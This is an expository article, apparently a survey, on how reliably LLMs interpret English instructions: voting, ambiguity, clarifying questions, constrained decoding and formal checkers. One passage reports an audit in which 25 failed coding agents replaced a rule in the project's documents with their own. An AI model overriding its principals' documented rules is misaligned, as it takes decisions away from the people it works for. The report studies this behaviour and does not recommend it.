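| | Success on one run | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

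A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish these two models. The second is much easier for its owner to work with, because testing each task once shows which tasks not to give it.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully turn the first kind of model into the second, because the server's batch size can still change the output, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed. The fixes from 2025 and 2026 remove this variation but don't make the output any more correct.

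Determinism also guarantees the same output only when the prompt is identical. A new invoice changes the prompt, and so does correcting a typo in the instructions. Dong and colleagues ran most of their tests with greedy decoding, and small changes in wording still turned successes into failures. An LLM used as an interpreter gets a slightly different input each day, so passing a test one day is weak evidence that it will follow the instructions correctly the next.

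Another way to reduce errors is to run the task three times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right when all three runs are right or exactly two are:

```
0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972
```

But errors usually aren't independent, because the runs share a model and a prompt. If the model always misreads 5% of the instructions and its other errors are random, three votes raise its accuracy from 90% to only about 94%, and no number of votes can raise it above 95%. On a deterministic server, voting on identical prompts doesn't help, because all three answers are the same.

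Extra runs help more when a program can pick out a correct answer. Dong and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and counted a success if at least one passed the check. With three samples, the small model Qwen3-4B did better than the best open model did with one. The gains leveled off at around 12 samples. Many real instructions have no such check. For example, no program can tell from a reminder whether the owner wanted to send it.

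### A state machine written in English

Word counts and bullet points are a long way from a real procedure, in which what happens next depends on what has happened so far. *FASTRIC* proposes writing such procedures as state machines in prose. A state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule for each input that leads from one state to another. The paper's example is a tutor for kindergarten math, which begins by asking the child to choose easy or hard questions and then follows these rules:

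| Current state | Child types | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | MORE | Easy |
| Easy | CHANGE | Hard |
| Hard | MORE | Hard |
| Hard | CHANGE | Easy |
| Either | anything else | Same state, and ask again |

In each state, the tutor asks a question, waits for the answer, marks it, and asks whether the child wants more of the same or a change. An ordinary program would store the state in a variable, but the LLM has to infer it from the conversation each time.

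The paper tests four versions of the prompt, from a short description (level 1) to numbered steps with explicit waits and a list of critical rules (level 4). Each conversation follows a script of 21 turns and ends at the tutor's first mistake. The score is the share of the 21 turns completed by then, averaged over 20 runs:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
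| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The child's scripted turns also count as correct, which inflates these scores. A tutor that makes its first mistake at turn 11 still scores 10/21, or 0.48.

DeepSeek's 60 perfect runs at levels 2 to 4 show that an LLM can repeatedly follow a short procedure in English without a mistake, but 60 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. The paper also tests only this one tiny procedure.

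The paper concludes that each model has its own best level of formality, but ChatGPT-5's collapse at level 4 may be due to a single rule rather than too much detail. Only level 4 includes the rule that the tutor must ask again after any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE", and the scripted child types "more" in lowercase. The author meant the rule to accept this, so when ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected it as invalid, that counted as a mistake. A Python program that compared the two strings would also reject it.

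The less detailed prompts have the opposite problem, because they leave out rules that the test checks. The level 1 prompt has no instruction to mark the child's answer, and the prompts at levels 1 to 3 have none for when the child answers "MORE or CHANGE?" with "yes". DeepSeek therefore got its perfect scores at levels 2 and 3 by supplying a missing rule, guessing the author's intention as a sensible human tutor would. ChatGPT-5, however, lost points for taking a rule literally, so the test mixes two kinds of precision that can conflict: following the prompt as written and doing what its author intended.

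### Long procedures in small steps

Even a very reliable interpreter will eventually fail on a long enough procedure. Suppose the owner has 200 unpaid invoices and the model makes the right decision about each one 99.9% of the time. If errors are independent, it will treat at least one customer wrongly on about 18% of mornings. With 1,000 decisions, that rises to about 63%.

The error rate may also rise as the answer gets longer. In Kutomanov's experiment, GPT-4o mini got fewer replacements right the further it was into its answer. When little else made the task harder, it could write about 3,300 words before its accuracy fell to 95%. Splitting a job into separate calls, such as one for each invoice, avoids long answers and keeps the instructions close to where the model applies them.

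Small steps also make voting more effective, because short answers are easy to compare. Software can repeat a step until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer, then the chance that the right one wins is

```
1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k )
```

For a model that gets 99% of single steps right, the results are striking:

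| Lead required | One step right | All of 1,000 steps right | All of 1,000,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 90% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.999999% | 99.999% | 99% |

Requiring one answer to lead by three votes takes only about 3.1 votes per step on average, because the first three votes nearly always agree. With this voting, a model that makes one mistake per hundred steps can in principle carry out a procedure of a million steps.

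The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the model usually misreads one type of invoice, voting makes the wrong answer almost certain to win for every invoice of that type. Different wordings of the same step might make the errors less alike, but the clustering Dong and colleagues found suggests some similarity would remain.

Somebody also has to divide the procedure into steps and make sure they happen in the right order. For the reminders, software would fetch the invoices, pass them to the model one at a time, count the votes, and record who has already received an email. That software is written in a formal language, and the LLM interprets only the English inside each step.

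## Experiments with ambiguous and incomplete instructions

Most of the benchmarks so far assume that each instruction has one right result. The reminder instruction doesn't, for two reasons. One is an ambiguity: a customer with two old invoices could get one reminder or two. If Old(y, x) is short for "y is an unpaid invoice billed to x and more than 30 days old", the two meanings are:

```
One per customer:   ∀x [ Customer(x) ∧ ∃y Old(y, x)  →  SendReminder(x) ]
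One per invoice:    ∀x ∀y [ Customer(x) ∧ Old(y, x)  →  SendReminder(x, y) ]
```

The other is underspecification. Both formulas contain "more than 30 days old" without specifying whether the 30 days start on the date of issue or the due date.

A grammar-based parser can list the readings of an ambiguous sentence, and a ranking model or a fixed rule then picks one. The parser lists no alternatives for the starting date, because whoever connected "older" to a database column chose that date for every user. An LLM that writes SQL chooses both the reading and the starting date at once, and the owner sees only the finished query. It could also offer both versions or ask a question, and researchers have tested whether it does.

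### Noticing a second reading

An ambiguous sentence leaves unclear what follows from it. If a clerk reports that "all the invoices have not been paid", it may or may not follow that no invoice has been paid. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 linguist-annotated examples based on this idea. When GPT-4 wrote out the separate meanings, crowdworkers judged 32% of its versions correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

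*Correct-Detect* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could tell which sentences in part of AmbiEnt were ambiguous. GPT-4o recognized between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous cases, depending on the prompt, and Llama's results fell within that range. With the prompt that led GPT-4o to recognize more ambiguous cases, its accuracy on the unambiguous ones fell from 74% to 69%. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 62 cases, so that drop may be a difference of three answers.

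These models are now old. A newer one, GPT-5.4, took a stricter test that uses SQL. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, and in SQL the difference is a pair of brackets:

```sql
WHERE (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20
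WHERE  genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller'  AND budget = 20
```

The prompt told the models to look for ambiguity and write one query for each reading. Saparina and Lapata then ran the queries on 131 ambiguous questions and 309 unambiguous ones:

| Model | Ambiguous questions: found every reading | Unambiguous questions: share of its queries that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 8.4% | 58.8% |
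| GPT-5.4, high effort | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 51.8% |
| Small model trained for this task | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Ordinary SQL mistakes alone can't explain GPT-5.4's low score on the ambiguous questions. At high effort, it found the right query for 82% of the unambiguous questions. The ambiguous ones had 2.3 readings on average, so if SQL mistakes were the only problem, it should have found every reading for roughly 64% of them.

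The small model has 4 billion parameters. It was trained with rewards for covering all the readings of ambiguous questions and for not adding extra readings to unambiguous ones. Its training questions came from the same dataset as the test, which helped. On a second dataset, which it had not trained on, it found every reading for 49% of the questions, while a much larger model given only a prompt did so for 38%. Models can evidently learn to notice different readings, which ordinary training hadn't taught GPT-5.4 to do very well.

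Running a model several times doesn't reveal the other readings either. Saparina and Lapata sampled ten answers to each question from the small model before its special training, using a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. The ten answers never covered every reading of an ambiguous question. Getting the same query ten times is therefore evidence that the model's output is repeatable, but not that the sentence has only one meaning.

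Prompting a model to look for more readings can produce implausible ones. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested open-weight models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models often missed real alternatives, and they also gave far-fetched ones when told to explain the possible meanings. Larger models and models trained to reason did better on the Chinese sentences, though Saparina and Lapata found no consistent benefit from reasoning models.

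### Asking or guessing

A model that overlooks the second reading of an instruction has no reason to ask about it. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models converse with a simulated user who had a particular reading in mind. The user answered relevant questions and corrected wrong guesses. When asked about something they had no preference about, the user replied, "Please proceed with your best judgment".

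Without any hint that the request was ambiguous, the models mostly answered at once. GPT-5.4 made about one wrong assumption per conversation. The table shows how many of its conversations were "clean", with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. The first column is what a model would score if it never asked and always guessed one valid reading:

| Task | Always guessing | GPT-5.4, no guidance | GPT-5.4, told to clarify | GPT-5.4, tuned prompt |
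|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 31% | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| SQL queries | 42% | 36% | 17% | 45% |
| Charts | 33% | 20% | 30% | 32% |

The values in the first column are low because the test includes one simulated user for every reading, and a single guess can satisfy only one of them. Real users don't divide evenly among the readings, so guessing the most likely reading would work more often outside the test.

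Telling GPT-5.4 to clarify ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions on the general questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it increased repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and made the conversations more than twice as long. The tuned prompt, which Dutta and colleagues wrote after studying 600 conversations, gave better results than no guidance on all three tasks, but most conversations still had at least one of these faults.

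In this test, an irrelevant question is one about a detail the user doesn't care about. The reminder instruction leaves out the email's subject line and the starting date in the same way, so a model needs some business knowledge to tell which one is worth asking about.

Asking clarifying questions also did little to improve the final answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the general questions was 63% without guidance and 60% when told to clarify. But the simulated user noticed and corrected every wrong guess that the checking software detected. An owner who can't read SQL wouldn't notice `issued_on` in a query, so a question beforehand would help that owner much more than this test suggests.

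### Coding agents with incomplete tasks

The user's answers make a larger difference when the task is a whole program. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) made incomplete versions of a standard set of software problems. Models had trouble telling the complete descriptions from the incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about an incomplete description, their performance improved by up to 74% over working alone.

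Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client before writing any code. A task counted as a success only if the program passed every test:

| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
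| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks after asking its questions.

The agents probably guess better than the scores of 5% and 6% indicate. The tests rely on a particular way of starting the program and a particular output format, and the agent learned some of these details from the client. A program that behaved sensibly could fail just because it took its input in a different form. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because it shows that the agents failed to get everything they needed even from a client who knew every requirement and always replied.

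Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on the requirements separately from the programming, and the agents gave wrong answers for 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Asking everything at the start also has limits. In the records of the original jobs, about 31% of the requirements that clients added after the first request came after the first quarter of the conversation.

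The agents in this test had instructions to ask, so the results don't show how often they would have asked on their own. A question also helps only if the user knows the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the user doesn't, in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In their main example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge those customers twice.

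Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files or by running the software, but the user's first instruction covers two at most. The researchers gave agents this partial instruction in two ways. One prompt told the agent to treat the instruction as complete, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate. A third group of runs used a full description. These are the success rates on the first attempt for four of the models:

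| Model | Partial instruction, taken literally | Partial instruction, taken as evidence | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3% | 11% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19% | 25% | 81% |

The eight strongest models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points when they had to work out the missing requirements themselves. The tasks leave out at least three of the five requirements by design, so the drop would be smaller on most ordinary requests. But Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions lacked something that later proved necessary. The agent could have worked out about half of the useful additions from the project itself.

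Feedback helped, but less than one might expect. After each failed attempt, a simulated user described one visible consequence, such as a customer charged twice. The stronger models fixed 45% of these reported problems on the next attempt and another 15% on the one after. Most often, an agent that failed had repaired the reported case but missed the rule behind it, so similar cases could still fail.

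In an audit of 100 failed runs, 25 agents replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of their own. Another 10 followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. It would not help to tell the model to trust its own judgment in the first case or to trust the user more in the second.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

If the model writes several candidate programs, software can look for cases where they behave differently and show those cases to the user. A group at Brown University built a tool called PICK on this idea. The Brown PLT Blog covered it in December 2025 and June 2026, and *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, contains the full studies.

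The tool's first use was for regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. They are short but hard to read. Prasad and colleagues show one that GPT-5 wrote when asked for dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy:

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

This pattern puts the month first, so it accepts 12-25-2026 and rejects 25-12-2026. Few people would notice that by reading the pattern, but anyone can see that it gets those two dates wrong.

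PICK starts by getting several candidates, usually about four, from one or more LLMs. It computes strings that some candidates accept and others reject, then shows the user two at a time to accept or reject. A candidate normally drops out after contradicting two of the user's judgments. The process ends when one candidate remains, or none. One of the study's tasks was to find a pattern for 24-hour times with two digits on each side of the colon. Here is how its four candidates treat three possible strings:

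| Candidate pattern | 9:30 | 09:30 | 27:80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour times without a leading zero | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 12-hour times, with "am" or "pm" optional | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 24-hour times with a leading zero (correct) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Any two digits, a colon, any two digits | rejects | accepts | accepts |

A user who wants the third pattern accepts 09:30 but rejects 9:30 and 27:80. These judgments eliminate the first candidate, which contradicts two of them. A few more strings would eliminate the second and fourth.

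Prasad and colleagues recruited people with programming experience online, with 50 in each group. One group chose a pattern directly from the list. The other two judged examples, either with the patterns in view or without them. The table shows how many people in each group got the right result:

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, patterns visible | Judged examples, patterns hidden |
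|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's, with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains on the first and third tasks are far too large to be due to chance. Only the group with hidden patterns did clearly better on times, and the small differences on variable names could easily be due to chance. Experienced people who chose from the list still made mistakes. None of the 13 who regularly used regular expressions got both the first and third tasks right.

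On the dates task, the right result was to reject every candidate. In a similar study of access-control policies, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to reject everything as people who chose from a list, even though a correct policy was available. Some of the success on dates may therefore come from a general tendency to reject everything. Wrongly rejecting every candidate is still better than accepting a wrong pattern.

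Prasad and colleagues also tested people who weren't assumed to know temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. By judging examples, they reached the right formula 56% of the time. People trained in this logic managed 43% and 44% in two earlier studies, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they had to write the formula themselves. Still, it suggests that people can often recognize the behavior they want even when they couldn't have specified it.

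The owner could settle both open questions about the reminders in this way. For the first, the owner would see a customer with two old invoices and choose between one email and two. For the second, the example would be an invoice that is 32 days old and two days overdue. But if every candidate query uses `issued_on`, no example can separate them on the second question, so the owner never sees it. LLMs tend to repeat the same interpretation, so Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models or deliberately altering the candidates.

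### Finding exactly what a sentence leaves open

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, go a step further and compute a formula for the undecided cases. They work at Amazon Web Services, where the sentences are security rules, but the reminder instruction shows the idea. Suppose an LLM proposes two conditions for an old invoice:

```
A  =  the business issued it more than 30 days ago
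B  =  payment was due more than 30 days ago

Undecided  =  A ∧ ¬B
```

No invoice is due before its date of issue, so a solver can prove that every invoice that satisfies B also satisfies A. An LLM then judges whether the sentence, in its context, clearly covers the invoices that satisfy A but not B. If the context doesn't settle this, those invoices remain undecided. The invoice that is two days overdue is one of them, and a single question about it would resolve the ambiguity.

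For a security rule, the method chooses a formula strict enough to block everything the rule forbids. Experts found its choice safe in all 20 cases they examined. Choosing the most common meaning among the LLM's formulas was unsafe in 25% of those cases. Without the ordering of candidates, the same LLM was also unsafe in 25% and rejected every formula in another 30%. The guarantee depends on the LLM's individual judgments being right, and a check of 152 further rules found at least three unsafe choices.

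The software company Cogna asks customers about such gaps in plain English. Garby's *Dealing with ambiguity* describes a tool that has an LLM write several versions of each part of an app, runs code in a test environment to see which versions really differ, and lets the customer choose. For an app that picks an employee to strike the office gong, it might ask what counts as a fair choice. The tool sensibly stores the answers separately from the customer's description, so later runs reuse them when they might otherwise guess again. Garby built the tool as an intern and gives no figures for its accuracy.

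### Missing details and unfamiliar phrasing

When people who have never programmed fail with LLMs, the evidence suggests it is mostly because they leave out details rather than because they phrase things badly. In the study of beginners' prompts that Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite, rewording a failed prompt rarely helped unless it added information. Three rewordings lowered GPT-5's score on IFEval by fewer than 6 points, while missing requirements lowered the scores of the strongest models in Liu and colleagues' experiment by more than 50. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide.

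An LLM accepts phrasings that a grammar-based parser would reject, so a beginner can get a working program without learning that the instructions were missing a detail.

Developers have begun to train models to look past the literal instruction. OpenAI took this position in October 2026 in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. This is an aim, and Liu and colleagues' results show how far models still were from doing it well. But the results support the aim, since each of the eight strongest models met more of the requirements when it treated the instruction as evidence than when it followed it literally.

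This helps faithfulness but weakens single meaning. Suppose two businesses give the same model the reminder instruction, and one has contracts that allow its customers 60 days to pay. A model that reads the contracts should write a different query for that business, even though the instruction is identical. With an LLM as interpreter, adding a contract to the files could change who gets a reminder even if nobody changes the instruction.

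## Systems that join language models to grammars and checkers

A model that reads the contracts before writing the query is more likely to choose the right starting date, but the owner can't count on it to make the same choice next time. Several research systems try to choose both well and consistently. They use a language model where a sentence needs judgment, and express the result in a formal language that software can check. They differ in how much they leave to the model. At one extreme, it only chooses which reading of a sentence to parse, and at the other, it keeps answering questions while the finished program runs.

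### A small grammar behind the model

Of these systems, Coppola's relies least on the language model to translate a sentence. An LLM corrects the spelling, picks a sense for each word and decides what each phrase attaches to. A small grammar then derives the logical form from the cleaned-up sentence. Coppola developed the grammar's rules by testing and refining an LLM's proposals.

Coppola's tests of older OpenAI models support this division of labor. In 20 sentences with a phrase whose attachment was ambiguous, GPT-4 chose the right attachment 19 times, and the Stanford Parser, a statistical parser, did so 10 times. But in complete parses, which link each word to the word it depends on, GPT-4o got only 12.4% of the links right, while the Stanford Parser got 91.3%. Unfamiliar conventions probably explain some of that gap, as they did with Minimal Recursion Semantics.

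GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the form of the question. It did no better than chance when Coppola asked whether a parse was correct, but it was right 95% of the time when the question pointed to the doubtful phrase. A grammar makes such questions easy to write, because comparing two derivations of a sentence shows where they differ. For the reminder instruction, software could ask whether "with an unpaid invoice" describes the customer or the sending.

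Once somebody saves the model's answers, the sentence has a single meaning, the result is repeatable, and a person can check each answer separately. Coverage is the weak point. The grammar can't yet parse the kinds of sentences in 32 of Coppola's own 44 reasoning tests. In Sarathy and colleagues' robot experiment, the parser rejected about a quarter of the sentences that an LLM had simplified for it.

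Microsoft's Office system uses a small language for commands and no grammar of English. The language has statements to select, insert, format and delete each kind of object, such as a slide or a piece of text. Gandhi and colleagues preferred it to a general-purpose language because models tend to invent property and function names when writing in general-purpose languages. A small language also has fewer ways to write the same command, which makes programs easier to check. Software parses the LLM's program, repairs some mistakes and converts the result into Office's own commands. Some repairs follow the designers' fixed preferences, so the repair step can also determine what a command means. For a request like "Make the slide look beautiful", every possible program in the small language has an exact meaning, but the language doesn't determine which one to choose.

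### Blocking tokens that break the grammar

In constrained decoding, software uses the grammar of the output language while the LLM is still writing. Before each token, it works out which tokens could come next in a valid output and blocks the rest. Here is a grammar with three rules for the age condition in the reminder query:

```
condition  →  column < limit
column     →  issued_on | due_on
limit      →  today - 30
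```

If `today - 30` counts as one token, the steps are:

| Text so far | Tokens the grammar allows next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `issued_on`, `due_on` |
| `issued_on` | `<` |
| `issued_on <` | `today - 30` |
| `issued_on < today - 30` | only the end marker |

Suppose that at the first step the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.55, `issued_on` 0.30 and `due_on` 0.15. The software sets "Sure" to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.45:

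```
p_mask(token) = p(token) / Z    if the grammar allows the token, otherwise 0

issued_on:  0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67
due_on:     0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33
```

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. After the first token, the grammar allows only one token at each step, so the output is certain to be one of two valid conditions. The mask doesn't guarantee that this condition means what the owner intended. If the owner counts from the due date, one of the two is wrong, and the mask has more than doubled its probability too.

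The right answer also became more likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mask never lowers the probability of the correct output, because it divides that probability by the product of the Z values along the way, and no Z is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, even if a person would understand it. In the example, a model that began with "Sure" might have gone on to give the right condition in an ordinary sentence.

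The proof also assumes that the grammar accepts the correct answer. Suppose customers have 30 days to pay, and without a mask the model would write `issued_on + 30 < today - 30`, which correctly adds the 30 days to get the due date. With the mask, the model can still begin with `issued_on`, but the grammar then blocks the plus sign. The output becomes `issued_on < today - 30`, which is valid but wrong. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) measured this effect on real code. Masks built from a complete grammar did at least as well as no mask, while incomplete ones reduced the share of working programs by up to 97%.

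Measurements of the effect on accuracy disagree, partly because merely asking for a format can lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects in six open-weight models. Requesting a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by 1.6. The request did not lower accuracy in three recent commercial models, but enforcing the XML format lowered the score of one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, by 59 points on a mathematics test.

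Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same in tests of eleven open models, and found that masks either left accuracy unchanged or improved it, by as much as 17.4%. The gains were most consistent when the mask also ruled out impossible answers, such as a word where the task needs a number. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reports that the mask itself lowered accuracy in three models, by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with the older Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON had a separate effect on their accuracy of between −5.7 and +3.4 points.

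Where the model reasons may explain part of this disagreement. If it has to reason inside a JSON field, the mask and the format can disturb the reasoning as well as the answer, a case the proof excludes. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely and convert the answer afterward. Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX (a typesetting format) lowered its writing quality by 6.8 points when it wrote and formatted in one step, but by only 0.5 when it formatted in a second step. This suggests letting the model reason in plain text first and masking only the formal query.

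Commercial services cannot always guarantee even the form of the output. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the standard language for describing JSON formats, and that none of their services could produce valid output for a form with 369 fields.

Valid output is also much easier to get than correct output. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In the three models tested with the format enforced, enforcement changed the accuracy of the values by at most 3.3 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that a mask is harmful when it turns a visible failure into a valid wrong answer. For example, a well-formed query with the wrong column can send emails to the wrong customers without the error message that a malformed query would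 produce.

### Checking the translation afterward

Other systems check the formula after the LLM writes it. The hybrid for robot commands checked whether the output followed the grammar and prompted the model again when it didn't. LTLGuard, a tool for translating English requirements into linear temporal logic, also tests whether the formulas can all be true together.

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, tested the tool with small open models on 70 requirements, adding one component at a time. Two of the models gave these results:

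| What the model had | Qwen2.5-14B: valid formula | Qwen2.5-14B: right meaning | Mistral-Nemo-12B: valid formula | Mistral-Nemo-12B: right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 95.7% | 68.5% | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| A grammar in the prompt | 57.1% | 34.2% | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| The same, with a mask | 97.1% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 27.1% |
| The same, with similar examples | 95.7% | 75.7% | 92.8% | 67.1% |

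Putting the grammar in the prompt made both models worse. The mask restored valid form, but both models still got fewer meanings right than with no grammar. Most of the improvement in getting meanings right came from the examples, which the software selected from a collection of 137 sentences paired with their formulas.

The stored examples also settle ambiguities. "Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that neither holds or that they don't both hold, and LTLGuard used whichever reading was in its stored example. A billing office could probably use a stored example to set the meaning of "older than 30 days" for all its instructions. This reliance on examples also makes the tool's test scores hard to interpret. LTLGuard got 75% of 36 difficult requirements right, but only 50% after Andresel and colleagues removed the stored examples that shared a template with the test. Accepting other plausible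 readings raised the 50% to 64%.

The consistency check tests whether requirements contradict one another. Given "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", the software reports that no sequence of events can satisfy all three. When Andresel and colleagues changed the second sentence to "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as a rule that nobody ever makes a request. That rule contradicts the third sentence, so an engineer who looked into the reported conflict would find the mistake. But the check misses mistakes that create no contradiction, such as a reminder query with the wrong date column.

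Running the program can expose more mistakes. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which translates sentences about Java programs into assertions (conditions that software can test while a program runs). In one example, if a program inserts an element into a list at a valid position, that position should then hold that element.

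An LLM writes five candidate assertions, and Monty discards any that don't compile. It then uses *fuzzing*, running the program on many automatically generated inputs, to see whether each assertion fails or crashes. An LLM also describes each candidate in English and compares the description with the original sentence, clause by clause, for a score between −1 and 1. Monty drops candidates that average below 0.6. One candidate for the list example scored 0.525 because it left out insertions at the end of the list.

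Finally, Monty takes the best candidate that passed the fuzzing and the best one that failed, finds a case where they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In the list example, the case is inserting `null`, Java's value for "nothing", which made one candidate crash. Monty keeps a failing candidate because the failure may come from a bug in the program, which a tool that kept only passing assertions could never reveal.

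| Model | Number of sentences | First answer was right | Monty's answers were right, when it gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 416 | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-oss | 416 | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 90.6% | 92.6% |

Most of the gain with Qwen2.5-Coder came from giving no assertion instead of a wrong one. Correct assertions rose only from 312 to 315, while wrong ones fell from 104 to 29, and 72 sentences got no assertion. With Claude Opus 4.8, which already made few mistakes, wrong assertions fell only from nine to seven.

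An LLM wrote the English sentences in these sets from the correct assertions, so they are probably tidier than what people write. But Qwen2.5-Coder improved by a similar amount, from 64% to 85%, on 39 sentences written by a person. The questions to the user contributed little, since they were needed for only nine of the 416 sentences with each model. A program with access to the correct assertion answered them in place of a user.

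Both models did much worse on 66 sentences that deliberately described false rules. GPT-oss got 55% of these right on its first answer, and 61% of Monty's answers were right when it used GPT-oss. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward assertions that look valid. This is a danger for someone who uses English rules to test software, because the model may turn a rule that the software breaks into one that the software follows.

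### Erring on the safe side

Acar and Goldweber's method, which computes a formula for the cases a sentence leaves undecided, searches for two formulas instead of one perfect translation. Everything that satisfies the *sufficient* formula also satisfies the sentence, and everything that satisfies the sentence also satisfies the *necessary* formula. A company that enforces a rule needs a sufficient formula so that no violation gets through. A customer who relies on the company to follow the rule needs a necessary formula, so as to assume nothing that the rule doesn't guarantee.

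Acar and Goldweber give the example of an Amazon security rule that all the methods of a web interface must have logging turned on. An LLM wrote ten translations. Let M mean "the interface has at least one method" and L mean "every method it has keeps a log". The two most common translations were:

```
Strict:    M ∧ L     (3 of the 10)
Lenient:   M → L     (4 of the 10)
```

They differ only for an interface with no methods, which the lenient formula accepts. A solver first arranges the formulas by strength, which gives the *entailment graph* that the method is named after. In the graph, an arrow leads from each formula to every weaker one that follows from it. The search for a sufficient formula starts with the strictest and moves toward more lenient ones. At each step, the solver computes which cases the next formula would add, and an LLM judges whether those cases satisfy the sentence:

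```
Added cases  =  lenient ∧ ¬strict  =  (M → L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L)  =  ¬M
```

The LLM judged that an interface with no methods doesn't clearly satisfy the rule, so the search stopped at the strict formula. A second search, in the opposite direction, looks for what the sentence guarantees. It doesn't guarantee that any methods exist, so the lenient formula is the necessary one. On Amazon's service, an interface with no logging set up is a violation, so the strict formula is the right one to enforce. A majority vote among the ten translations would have picked the lenient one.

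If the LLM wrongly rejects the added cases in the first search, the search stops early and the rule is stricter than necessary. Only a wrong acceptance can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the chosen formula is safe to enforce if the LLM never wrongly accepts a step. In their study of 20 rules, the LLM accepted 30 steps across both searches. A solver could test 23 of these against expert-approved formulas, and 22 were right. The wrong one didn't affect the final choice.

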